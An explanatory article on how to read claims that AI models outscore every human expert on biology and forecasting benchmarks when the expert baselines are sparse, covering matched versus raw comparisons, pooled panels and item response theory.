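# Claims that AI models beat every expert: the statistics of incomplete human baselines

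## Expert baselines with missing answers, and the claims built on them

An expert baseline is a set of scores that human specialists earned on a test, which evaluators collect to compare with an AI model's score. A model's 52% on a hard biology test means little to an outsider who doesn't know that working virologists average 22% on questions from that test. Since about 2024 the comparison has increasingly favoured the models, and evaluators now report that some of them score above every expert who took a given test. The baselines behind these reports are usually incomplete. The model attempted all the questions, while most experts answered only some, and different experts answered different ones. How strongly such a baseline supports the claim is a statistical question. The main cases are biology tests that AI developers cite when they judge whether a new model could help someone cause a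 catastrophe.

### "100th percentile" on four tests

In April 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that researches catastrophic biological risks, had a week of access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's model GPT-5.5. It ran four of its own question-and-answer tests on the later version. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions, most of them with an image, about troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) applies the same approach to standard molecular biology laboratory methods, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) applies it to work on certain human pathogens. World Class Bio (WCB) has 96 open-answer questions on knowledge that SecureBio believes only a handful of specialists have.

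The model scored 52.0% on VCT, 56.2% on MBCT, 64.7% on HPCT and 53.2% on WCB. SecureBio placed it in the "100th percentile" of human experts on all four, meaning it outperformed every expert who took each test. A model can do that and still get close to half the questions wrong because the tests are difficult by design and, in the multiple-response format, a test-taker must select all the correct options to get the mark.

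SecureBio added that experts often receive only some of the questions and don't complete the whole test. According to a chart caption for WCB, the model outperformed all the experts except one, who had answered only two questions. Yet the percentile given for WCB is the 100th. If the model beats all but one of N experts, it is ahead of (N − 1)/N of them, which is 95% for a panel of 20 and rounds to 100% only for a panel of 200 or more. So either the percentile excludes the expert with two answers, or the percentile and the chart rest on different comparisons. Excluding that expert would be defensible, since two answers are weak evidence about anyone, but it requires choosing a minimum number of answers for an expert to count.

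The model's scores are averages over at least ten runs, with margins of 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. These margins don't include the uncertainty in the experts' scores, which is many times larger for an expert who answered only a handful of questions. SecureBio reports the percentile without a margin.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* repeated the claim for OpenAI's next flagship model, reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on each of the four tests. The report followed the model's limited release in June 2026. OpenAI listed the best scores from that assessment in the model's system card, the safety documentation that accompanies a release. SecureBio's results for the following generation appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

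| Test | GPT-5.5, pre-release version | GPT-5.6 Sol, strongest configuration | GPT-6 Astra, refused questions excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | 53.5% | 57.8% |
| MBCT | 56.2% | 60.0% | not given |
| HPCT | 64.7% | 68.4% | 65.9% |
| WCB | 53.2% | 68.3% | 61.6% |
| Standing against experts | 100th percentile on all four | above every expert on all four | not given |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because the configurations and the treatment of refusals differ. Even a single model's score can vary. OpenAI gives 59.7% for GPT-5.5 on WCB, but the version that SecureBio tested in April scored 53.2%.

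OpenAI's summary of the GPT-6 Astra results gives no expert percentile, but one would have added little, because a model that has outscored every expert on a panel can't get a higher percentile against that panel. On WCB, OpenAI's models had reached that limit before GPT-5.5, since SecureBio described the 100th percentile there as consistent with earlier OpenAI models. One of those, GPT-5.2 Pro, had scored 63.2%, ten points more than the GPT-5.5 version, but the percentile doesn't show this difference because it is the same for both models.

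Other companies' models have improved in the same way. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the 100th percentile on VCT before any OpenAI model did. Anthropic reported that its model Claude went from underperforming the experts on VCT to comfortably exceeding them within a year. SecureBio now keeps a public dashboard of its scores for models from nine companies, and lists frontier models surpassing human-expert baselines as one of its two main results. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *SecureBio AI* that all the frontier laboratories, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, have cited the organisation's evaluations in model cards or risk management frameworks.

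### The response matrix

Test specialists call a single question or task an item. A response matrix has a row for each expert and a column for each item, and each cell shows whether the expert got the item right, got it wrong or was never asked it. The invented example below has three experts and six items, and a dash means that the expert never saw the item.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Own score | Model's score on the same items |
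|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | right | wrong | right | wrong | – | – | 50% | 75% |
| Expert B | – | wrong | – | – | wrong | right | 33% | 67% |
| Expert C | – | – | right | – | wrong | – | 50% | 0% |
| Model | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | 67% | |

Half of the experts' cells are empty. Expert A answered four items, Expert B three and Expert C two, and no item went to all three experts. In a sparse, unbalanced assignment like this one, each expert answers few items, and the experts differ in which items they answer and how many. Real matrices can be much emptier. The WCB expert who answered two questions left 94 of 96 cells blank.

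A panel percentile is the share of the experts tested whom the model outscored. Two easy ways to compute it from this table give different results. The first compares the model's 67% on the whole test with each expert's own score. The model outscores all three experts, which puts it in the 100th percentile. The second is a matched comparison, which compares the model with each expert only on the items that the expert answered. The model then beats A and B but loses to C, who by luck or skill got item 3 right where the model failed, and the percentile drops to the 67th.

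Neither figure is a population percentile, the share of all experts of a given kind whom the model would outscore, though readers tend to take "beats 100% of virologists" that way. A panel is only a small part of a profession. For two of its own biology tests, OpenAI drew its expert scores from 19 and 12 PhD scientists.

### The virologists of 2025

Matched comparison became prominent in this field with the first VCT results, in April 2025. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how SecureBio built the test. SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, partly by talking to dozens of them at a conference, and 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then removed questions that non-experts could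 answer with a web search, which left 322, including 221 with an image.

For the baseline, virologists answered subsets of the test that SecureBio had tailored to their declared areas of expertise. They averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on their subsets. According to the announcement *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, the experts could use the internet.

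The averages of 43.8 for o3 and 22.1 for the virologists come from different sets of questions, so their ratio does not show that o3 was twice as good as a virologist. The model's average covers all 322 items, while the experts' average pools many small selections that may have been easier or harder than the test as a whole. The 94% figure does not have this problem, because each virologist and the model faced the same questions.

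Older models also did well by that measure. SecureBio put Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.6% on the test, in the 81st percentile, and a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 33.6%, in the 75th. The first model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, more than a year before anyone published the comparison. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary on the same results by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, placed Gemini 1.5 Pro in the 67th percentile, OpenAI's o1 in the 89th and its GPT-4o in the 53rd. The GPT-4o figure is consistent with Cai's remark in the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (2025) that the model matched the median virologist within the virologist's own narrow area.

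The accounts differ slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott put o3 in the 95th percentile and mention 57 virologists as co-developers, while SecureBio gives 94% and counts 68 contributors. The first discrepancy looks like rounding, since each expert in a panel of fewer than a hundred accounts for more than one percentage point. The second may come from counting different groups. Neither affects the main finding, but neither 57 nor 68 is the number of experts who took the test, which matters a great deal for how much a percentile can show.

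Between o3 and the GPT-5.5 version, the VCT score rose by about eight points and the percentile went from the 94th to the 100th. If the panel stayed the same, the later model outscored at most a handful of people whom o3 had not. We can't tell from the percentile whether it did so because it was better at virology or because those people had answered few questions.

SecureBio attributed the low human scores to how the VCT answers were set. Each answer represents a few virologists' consensus, which individual experts were worse at finding than SecureBio had expected, while the leading models were good at it. If that is right, the models outscore experts partly because they agree more often with the virologists behind the answer key, so it matters who wrote the key as well as which experts took the test.

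### Why experts leave questions blank

Many of the gaps are due to limited money and time. Suppose a VCT question takes a virologist fifteen minutes, a modest allowance for a hard problem with an image and a web search. The whole test would take about 80 hours, or two working weeks, and a panel of fifty would need some 4,000 hours. Few active scientists would agree to it. Those who did would tire, and fatigue would affect their last hundred answers. A complete matrix collected this way could therefore make the model look better against the experts than a sparse one would.

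Expert baselines are even harder to collect for practical tasks. ABC-Bench, another SecureBio test, consists of three tasks in which an AI agent designs DNA fragments or programs a laboratory robot. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* explains that human participants needed a PhD in biology, a year of molecular biology experience and two years of coding experience, which shrinks the pool of candidates. The human baseline took 175 hours of work. For ABLE, a protein-design test of nine tasks, SecureBio had expert baselines for only three. The matrix is therefore missing whole columns, and no statistical method can support a claim about experts on the other six tasks.

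Some answers are missing because experts specialise, and paying them more would not fill those gaps. Virologists work on particular viruses with particular techniques, so an evaluator learns little about their skill in their own work by asking about an unfamiliar method. SecureBio therefore tailored the subsets to see how virologists did on methods they counted among their top competencies. This is a harder comparison for the model than testing virologists on questions drawn at random from across the field, and it makes the 2025 result more impressive. But tailoring also means that a virologist's 30% and a colleague's 20% may reflect different questions as much as different skill. WCB is designed around questions that hardly anyone can answer, so a person who answered all of them would mostly be guessing.

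Some answers have to be missing because the expert already knows the question from helping to build the test. AI Frontiers specifies that the virologists received questions they had not helped write or review. This rule is needed only if some of the people who built the test also took it. It presumably excludes the most questions for the experts who contributed the most, and in the specialties they know best, so the missing answers are not random.

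Models have few of these limitations. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models ten times each on eight biology benchmarks, which no human panel could match. Models do leave gaps when they refuse to answer, and evaluators treat those gaps warily. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of HPCT and scored higher than the GPT-5.5 version on the remainder, but SecureBio did not declare it the winner. On its charts, SecureBio draws models that refuse more than a quarter of a test as semi-transparent points and adds a warning sign when refusals pass 90%. Under the same convention, an expert who answered two of 96 questions would get both the semi-transparent point and the warning sign.

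Outsiders cannot redo the calculation with a stricter rule for the experts. MBCT, HPCT and WCB are not public, and SecureBio reports performance as overall summary statistics so that developers cannot optimise for particular tasks. It also withholds some tasks from everyone outside the organisation. This secrecy helps keep the tests out of models' training data, but readers have to ask SecureBio how many questions each expert answered, or how the percentile would change without the experts who answered the fewest.

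## What "beats every expert" can mean

"Beats every expert" can refer to at least six different estimands, the exact quantities that a study is trying to estimate. For example, an evaluator can compare whole scores or matched items. The same answers can support the claim under one estimand but not under another.

### A test with three experts

The invented test below has six easy items and six hard ones. A 1 marks a right answer, a 0 marks a wrong one, and a dash again marks an unseen item.

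| | Easy items 1–6 | Hard items 7–12 | Own score | Model's score on the same items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 58% | |
| Expert A | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | – – – – – – | 67% | 83% |
| Expert B | – – – – – – | 1 0 1 1 0 0 | 50% | 33% |
| Expert C | – – – – – – | – 1 1 – – – | 100% | 50% |

On raw scores, A beats the model by 67% to 58%, and the model beats B by 58% to 50%. Both results reverse on matched items. Of A's six items, the model got five right and A got four. Of B's hard items, B got three right and the model got two. C beats the model on both measures, though C's lead on matched items comes entirely from item 9.

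The model is at the 33rd percentile of the panel under both methods, because it beats one of the three experts each time. But it beats B on raw scores and A on matched scores, and an evaluator who published only the percentile would hide this difference.

The results reverse because the experts faced different mixes of items. The model gets 83% of easy items and 33% of hard ones, so on a test where a share *w* of the items is easy, its expected score is

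0.83*w* + 0.33(1 − *w*).

The model's score is 83% when every item is easy, 58% when half are and 33% when none are. Its 58% therefore depends partly on the test's even split between easy and hard items. A's test had only easy items (*w* = 1), so the comparable score for the model is 83%.

The same mechanism produces Simpson's paradox, in which one side does better within every group but worse once the groups are combined. Suppose a fourth expert, D, gets four of five easy items right and the only hard item wrong. D scores lower than the model on both easy items (80% versus 83%) and hard items (0% versus 33%). Yet D's overall score is higher, at 67% versus 58%, only because five of D's six items were easy.

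A matched comparison removes this problem for any one pair, but it discards the model's other answers and can leave few items to compare. Only two of the model's twelve answers count in the comparison with C.

### Six readings

| Reading | What has to be true | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win | The model's score on the whole test is higher than each expert's own score. | No, the model beats only B. |
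| Matched win | The model outscores each expert on the items that expert answered. | No, the model beats only A. |
| Higher ability than the panel | The model's ability, which a statistical model estimates by allowing for item difficulty, exceeds that of each expert tested. | Unknown without such an estimate. |
| Higher ability than the profession | The model's ability exceeds that of every expert in the field, including all those who never took the test. | Unknown, and three people could hardly settle it. |
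| New solution | The model solves at least one item that no expert on the panel solved. | Yes, item 5. |
| Pooled win | The model outscores the panel's combined answer. | No, the model has 7 right answers and the panel has 8 if one member's success is enough. |

Some of these readings imply others. A model that is more able than everyone in a profession is also more able than the members who took the test. A model that gets more questions right than the panel members did between them must have got at least one right that none of them did. Otherwise, one reading can be true while another is false, and none of the six guarantees all the other five.

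If B were the only expert on the panel, the model would win the raw comparison but lose the matched one. If A were the only expert, the results would be reversed.

A new solution is often the easiest of the six to achieve when the matrix is sparse. In the example, the model has one on item 5, even though it loses to two of the three experts by either method. Item 5 is easy, but only expert A tried it, so "no expert solved it" means only that A got it wrong.

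The two readings about ability describe a lasting trait, but any score also depends on luck. Suppose the model is abler than every expert alive, and C has a 40% chance of getting each hard item right. C still gets two out of two 16% of the time, and the model can't beat that perfect score on either raw or matched scores. Luck can also favour the model, which may beat everyone on a small panel but lose to some of them on a longer test.

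Whether the model has a pooled win depends on how the evaluator combines the experts' answers. In the table, the panel gets credit for an item if any member solved it. If the model improved until it missed only item 9, it would have 11 right answers to the panel's 8 but would still lose to C, who got both items 8 and 9. A model can also beat the panel and lose to one of its members under majority voting. If three experts answer the same ten questions, one might get nine right while the other two get the same four right and pick the same wrong answer on the other six. Those two would decide every vote, so the panel would score four. A model that scored six would beat the panel but lose to the expert who scored nine.

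Evaluators rarely make clear in published claims which meaning they intend. The 2025 comparison of o3 with virologists was matched. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio wrote that the model "scored higher than any human subject matter expert" on each knowledge test, which could mean either a raw win or a matched win.

The difference between comparing raw scores and comparing scores on the same questions might explain GPT-5.5's result on World Class Bio. SecureBio placed the model at the 100th percentile, although it did not beat one expert, who had answered two questions. If that expert got one of the two right, the expert's raw score was 50%, just under the model's 53.2%. The model would then beat everyone on raw scores but could still tie or lose on those two questions. This is a guess, which one sentence about the method would have made unnecessary. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting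 chemical and biological evaluations, calls for model reports to state any differences between the AI's test and the human baseline test.

### What tailoring does to a ranking

A matched win is more impressive when the questions are tailored to the expert. But the model then takes a different test against each expert, so its wins and losses can't be combined into a ranking.

In the example, A might be a specialist in the easy topic and B in the hard one. The model beats A and loses to B. A and B have no items in common, so these results can't show which of them is better, and B might do worse than A on the easy topic. The tailored results also can't show who would win on the whole test. B outscored the model on the hard items but would still finish behind it overall if B got three or fewer of the easy items right.

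Tailoring can also reverse the order of two models, giving the one with the lower score on the full test the higher panel percentile. Suppose one model gets five easy items and no hard ones right, for a total of 42%, and another gets three of each, for 50%. On matched items, the 42% model beats A, so it outscores one expert in three. The 50% model loses to A, ties with B and can at best tie with C, so it outscores none of them.

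The mix of specialties on the panel has a similar effect. If ten experts resembled A and one resembled B, the easy topic would determine ten of the eleven comparisons, although it makes up only half the test. Each topic's weight in a panel percentile from tailored subsets therefore depends on how many of its specialists agreed to take part. Reweighting the topics can change a percentile of 94 or 67, but not the result of a model that wins every matched comparison.

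Tailored scores cause further confusion when someone turns them into a single pass mark. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this by giving 31% as a score that exceeds the median expert's on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The 31% applies to the whole test, while each expert's score comes from a subset tailored to that expert's field. A model could reach 31% overall by doing very well on one group of pathogens and badly on the rest, and still score below most of the specialists on their own questions.

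### Averages compared with averages

Justen's comparison directly supports none of the six readings. The study takes models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and compares each model's mean score with the expert mean that each benchmark's makers published. The best score on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored twice as high as the expert virologists. Several models also matched or passed the experts on other tests, including the biology questions in GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) and a set of DNA-cloning problems from LAB-Bench.

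To put the benchmarks on one chart, Justen rescaled each score as

(model's accuracy − experts' accuracy) / (1 − experts' accuracy).

A model that equals the experts' average gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1. If the experts average 22% and a model scores 44%, the model gets 0.22/0.78, or 0.28. Its score is double the experts' average, and a little over a quarter of the way from that average to a perfect score.

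A model can score well above the experts' mean and still below some of the experts. Suppose five experts score 4%, 8%, 10%, 28% and 60%. A model at 44% doubles their mean of 22%, but one of the five still beats it. The headline result is also lopsided because it compares the best of 27 models with the average expert. A fairer comparison would use the best expert, whose score can't be determined from the published means. The means are adequate for the study's main purpose of tracking models over time, where the expert figure is just a fixed reference line.

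Justen also found that scores on three of the benchmarks levelled off well below 100%, and suspected that the benchmarks contained errors. On a test with errors, a small lead over experts may only mean that the model's answers match mistakes in the answer key more often than the experts' answers do.

It also matters whether the human figure is a mean or a median. A model above the median has outscored at least half the panel on raw scores, while a model above the mean may have outscored more or fewer than half. In the group of five above, the median is 10% and the mean is 22%. SecureBio's 22.1% for the virologists was an average, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the same 22.1% as the "median domain expert baseline" for 350 virology questions from SecureBio. The mean and median could be equal for SecureBio's virologists, but it is more likely that somebody relabelled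 the figure.

### The panel's combined answer

OpenAI used three kinds of human comparison for four biology tests in that system card. How GPT-5.5 Instant, a model built to answer quickly, compared with humans depended on the test and the kind of comparison.

| Test | Human comparison | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | Median expert, 22.1% | Above |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended, 108 questions | Consensus of experts, 54% | Below |
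| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Consensus of experts, 80% | Just above if refusals count as right answers, below if they don't |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | Expert at the 80th percentile, 36.4% | Below |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't show how much harder it is to beat a consensus than a median. An earlier result on the tacit-knowledge test can, because it includes both figures. In its December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI put the median expert at 57% and the consensus at 80%. Every model in that comparison beat the median but none beat the consensus, so "better than the experts" was true if it meant the typical expert and false if it meant the group.

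OpenAI doesn't explain in the GPT-5.5 Instant card how it formed the consensus. A win over pooled experts means little unless the evaluator states how their answers were combined, because the method can change their score greatly. Suppose five experts work independently and each has a 57% chance of answering any given question correctly. If the group's answer is right only when at least three of them are, the group scores 63%. If it gets credit whenever anyone is right, it scores 99%. A group that discussed each question would probably score somewhere in between, since an expert who knows the answer often, but not always, persuades the others.

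### Questions that no expert solved

Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (April 2026) describes a benchmark focused on new solutions. Each of its 99 questions requires working out a fact from raw biological data, such as which organ a sample of cells came from or which gene the experimenters had disabled. The question writers took the answers from known properties of the data or from separate laboratory checks, so they could set questions they might not have been able to solve themselves. Each writer still had to show that the data contained the necessary signal.

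Up to five specialists then tried each question from scratch. Anthropic labelled a question human-solvable if at least one specialist got it right, and 76 questions qualified. It removed four of the remaining questions as malformed and called the other 23 human-difficult. Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in the comparison, solved 30% of those. Anthropic concluded that on a meaningful fraction of the difficult tasks Claude "outperforms panels of five domain experts".

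Beating every expert on a panel means less the more likely the panel was to miss a question that specialists can solve. If each of *n* experts independently has a chance *p* of solving it, all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Each expert's chance | All 2 fail | All 5 fail | All 20 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 12% |
| 25% | 56% | 24% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | under 0.1% |

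If one specialist in four can solve a question, all five members of a panel would miss it 24% of the time. With two experts, both would miss it 56% of the time, and "up to five" allows for questions that only two people tried. Experts with similar training tend to fail on the same questions, so the real chance that everyone misses is higher than the table gives. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* makes the related point that a larger or different panel might have solved some of the 23.

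If all 99 questions were equally hard and every expert had a 25% chance of solving each one, a panel of five would fail on a given question about 24% of the time. That would leave about 23 questions unsolved, which is the number Anthropic reported. So the split between solved and unsolved questions alone can't rule out that all the questions were equally hard for people.

The models' results make it unlikely that luck alone sorted the questions, because each model would then have scored about the same on both sets. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview solved 82.6% of the human-solvable questions and 29.6% of the human-difficult ones, and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 36.8% and 5.2%. So the difficult set is harder, at least for models, but it probably still contains some questions that the panel missed only through bad luck.

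Faulty questions also tended to end up in the difficult set, because experts can match a wrong answer key only by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that outside feedback had led it to remove six more of the 23 difficult questions, but only three of the 76 solvable ones. Including the four it had dropped earlier, it removed 10 of the 27 questions that no expert had solved.

The removals complicate comparisons over time. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 5 at 49.4% on the reduced set, compared with 29.6% for Mythos Preview on the full set in April. But if Mythos Preview had failed all six deleted questions, removing them would have raised its score to 40%. Up to half of the apparent gain could therefore come from the change in questions.

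### One success in five attempts

Claude attempted each question five times and repeated its successes less consistently on the difficult set. Anthropic had Mythos Preview analyse the consistency of the earlier models and judged the analysis sound. Of the human-solvable problems that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% at least four times. On the difficult set, that share fell to 44%, and it solved another 44% only once or twice. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share fell further, from 75% to 22%.

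Opus 4.6's average on the difficult set was 23.5%. That average and the two shares of 44% fit a total of nine problems, four that the model solved nearly every time, four that it solved once or twice and one in the middle. How many of the 23 questions it "solved" then depends on the rule:

- Counting a problem if any attempt succeeded gives nine, or 39%.
- Averaging over all attempts gives 23.5%.
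- Counting only problems solved at least four times in five gives four, or 17%.

The human-solvable label follows the most generous of these rules, since it required only one success among up to five experts. The comparable figure for Opus 4.6 is therefore 39%. But this rule can also make a model appear to beat experts when it is only as good as they are. Suppose the model and each of five experts have a 20% chance of solving a question. There is a 33% chance that all five experts fail and a 67% chance that the model succeeds at least once in five attempts, so there is about a 22% chance that the question counts as one that the model solved and the experts didn't. The four problems that Opus 4.6 solved almost every time are much better evidence of an ability that the panel lacked.

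### The same panel as a pooled opponent

The BioMysteryBench figures also allow a rough test of a pooled win. If the panel gets credit for every question that any member solved, it scored 76 out of 99 in April, or 77%. Mythos Preview's two solve rates combine to 70% of all the questions, so it scored lower than the panel as a whole, even though it solved problems that no expert on the panel could.

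By July the revised benchmark had 73 solvable questions and 17 difficult ones, which puts the panel at 81.1%. Anthropic's rates for Opus 5, 90.1% on the solvable questions and 49.4% on the difficult ones, combine to 82.4%, slightly above the panel. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), an independent leaderboard that averages three runs per model, puts Opus 5 at 79.3%, slightly below the panel. The leaderboard's top model in early November, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 81.1%, the same as the panel to one decimal place.

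This is a demanding standard, because the panel had up to five people per question and needed only one to be right. In practice, someone would also have to work out which of the five to believe. A single expert would have scored lower, possibly much lower. If each expert had a 25% chance of solving every question, five of them together would solve 76% of the test, very close to the panel's result in April. At the other extreme, each expert could have solved nearly all of the 76 solvable questions alone. The solvable and difficult labels are consistent with both cases, so a model that scores 70% might be far ahead of every individual on the panel or behind most of them.

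## Item response theory when experts answer different questions

In the invented twelve-question test, expert C saw only two questions, both hard, and got both right, while the AI model got seven of the twelve right. To compare them, an evaluator has to estimate how hard each question is and give more credit for the hard ones. Methods range from simple subtraction to item response theory (IRT), and all rely on assumptions about the missing answers.

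### Subtracting the difficulty

The simplest method treats each score as a sum:

score of test-taker *i* on item *j* = skill of *i* + easiness of *j* + luck.

Statisticians call this a two-way fixed effects model because it has one number (an "effect") for each test-taker and one for each item. A computer finds the numbers that together best fit all the recorded answers. If everyone did badly on an item, its easiness is low, and missing it lowers an expert's number less than missing an easier item would.

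For simplicity, suppose the six easy items in the example share one effect and the six hard items share another. Only the AI model answered both kinds, so we can estimate the gap between them only from its answers. It got 83% right on the easy items and 33% on the hard ones, a gap of 50 points. A test with half of each kind is then 25 points harder than the one A took and 25 points easier than the one B and C took. A's 67% becomes 42%, B's 50% becomes 75%, and C's 100% becomes 125%, while the AI model stays at 58%. The order now agrees with the matched comparisons, but C's adjusted score is above the maximum possible. The adjustment also depends on a single test-taker. If the AI model had scored lower on the hard items, B and C would have gained even more.

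ForecastBench, a benchmark of predictions about future events, uses this method for half of its questions. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. New questions arrive every two weeks, so forecasters rarely face the same set. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the benchmark's difficulty-adjusted Brier score. A Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The benchmark estimates difficulty with two-way fixed effects for questions generated from public data series, and with the market's own Brier score for questions taken from prediction markets. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that a secondary leaderboard applies fixed effects to the market questions too, but the main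 one doesn't.

The adjustment allows comparisons between forecasters who have no questions in common. Bastani and colleagues put the superforecasters at 0.081 and GPT-4.5 at 0.101, although the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The comparison relies entirely on other AI models that shared questions with each side. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the same superforecasters (p = 0.41). The institute warned that extrapolating from the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

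In the institute's simulations, according to Dominus, rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, against 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score. But subtraction is accurate only if a hard question adds the same amount to everyone's error. Dominus checked this on 423,396 forecasts for market questions and found that when the market's error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two thirds of a unit. Subtracting the market's whole error therefore gives too much credit to forecasters who get hard questions. This bias was small for the superforecasters because of their mix of questions, and correcting for it moved their adjusted market score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. It might be larger for an expert panel with tailored questions.

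### The Rasch model and its extensions

IRT also gives each test-taker and each item a number, but it uses them to calculate the chance of a right answer, which can't go above 100%. The simplest version is the Rasch model:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both in units called logits. When the two are equal, the chance of a right answer is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one logit above difficulty, 88% at two logits and 95% at three. Each additional logit adds less, from 23 points for the first to 7 for the third, which is how the formula avoids results like C's 125%.

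The Rasch model assumes that all items separate strong test-takers from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each item a discrimination, *a*:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

If *a* is 2, a test-taker one logit above the item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly, and a test-taker one logit below has a 12% chance. If *a* is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%, so a right answer is much weaker evidence of ability.

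A three-parameter model adds *c*, the chance that someone with very low ability gets the item right anyway:

P(right) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

On a question with four options and one right answer, *c* is around 25%. It is much lower on VCT's multiple-response questions, which require a fully correct selection. Five options allow 31 different selections, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time, and an analyst could reasonably leave *c* out. Luck still matters for experts with partial knowledge, because a virologist who is sure about three of the five options has four selections left and a 25% chance of guessing the right one.

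All-or-nothing marking makes a multiple-response question an ordinary right-or-wrong item. Answers that graders score against a rubric can have several levels, and evaluators can either set a pass mark or use a model for ordered scores. *A Monte Carlo simulation study of sample size requirements* names two such models, the graded response model and the generalized partial credit model. The graded response model gives each score level *k* its own difficulty:

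P(score of at least *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − bₖ)).

By the rule of thumb in *Sample Size and Item Calibration Stability* (Linacre, 1994), an item with five score levels carries about as much information as four right-or-wrong items, but it needs at least ten answers at each level. A single five-level question therefore needs at least 50 experts, and more if their scores don't spread evenly across the levels.

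### Estimating ability from the answered items

To estimate an expert's ability, a statistician writes down the likelihood, which is the probability of the expert's actual answers for each possible value of θ. The likelihood is a product with a factor of P for each right answer, a factor of 1 − P for each wrong answer, and no factor for items the expert never answered.

Suppose the easy items in the example have a difficulty of −1 and the hard ones +1. Expert A got four of six easy items right, so A's likelihood is P⁴(1 − P)², where P is the chance of getting an easy item right. It is highest when P is 4/6. The Rasch formula then puts A's ability 0.69 logits above the difficulty of the easy items, at −0.31. The standard error is

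1 / √(sum of P(1 − P) over the answered items) = 1 / √(6 × ⅔ × ⅓) = 0.87.

| | Items answered | Right | Estimated ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 6 easy | 4 | −0.31 | 0.87 |
| Expert B | 6 hard | 3 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Expert C | 2 hard | 2 | infinite | – |
| AI model | 6 easy, 6 hard | 7 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

B is 0.57 logits ahead of the AI model, but the standard error of that difference is 1.05, so the 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to 2.6. The data are consistent with B being much better or much worse than the model. The AI model's lead of 0.73 over A is just as uncertain.

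Lord (1974), in *Estimation of Latent Ability and Item Parameters when there are Omitted Responses*, warned against counting omitted items as wrong. In the example, doing so would lower A's estimated ability from −0.31 to −0.87. C, who made no mistakes, would drop to −1.93 and rank last because of ten unanswered questions.

In practice, the difficulties aren't known in advance, so the analyst has to estimate them from the same answers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) describes a method that starts from rough values. It estimates the abilities with the item values fixed, then the item values with the abilities fixed, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Adding one logit to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the analyst also has to choose a zero point, such as the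 average difficulty. The standard errors in the table treat the difficulties as known, so they understate the uncertainty on a real panel, where a few experts' answers have to determine both the abilities and the difficulties.

### Experts with perfect scores

C's ability estimate is infinite because C got both questions right, and a higher ability always fits two right answers better. If evaluators took this estimate literally, no AI model could beat C. An expert who gets every question wrong has an estimate of minus infinity. Getting every question wrong is common on hard tests with few questions per person. At the virologists' average of 22%, an expert who answers five questions has a 29% chance of getting none right.

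The usual remedy is a prior, an assumption about how abilities vary among the people who might have taken the test. With a standard normal prior, most abilities lie within one logit of zero and very few are more than three logits from zero. Multiplying the likelihood by this bell curve makes C's most probable ability 1.0. B's estimate falls from 1.00 to 0.60, A's rises from −0.31 to −0.17, and the AI model's falls from 0.43 to 0.30.

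Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage, and it is strongest for people who answered few questions. When the questions suit the test-taker's level, an estimate from two answers gets about a third of the weight and the prior gets the rest. The estimate's weight rises to 60% with six answers and 96% with a hundred.

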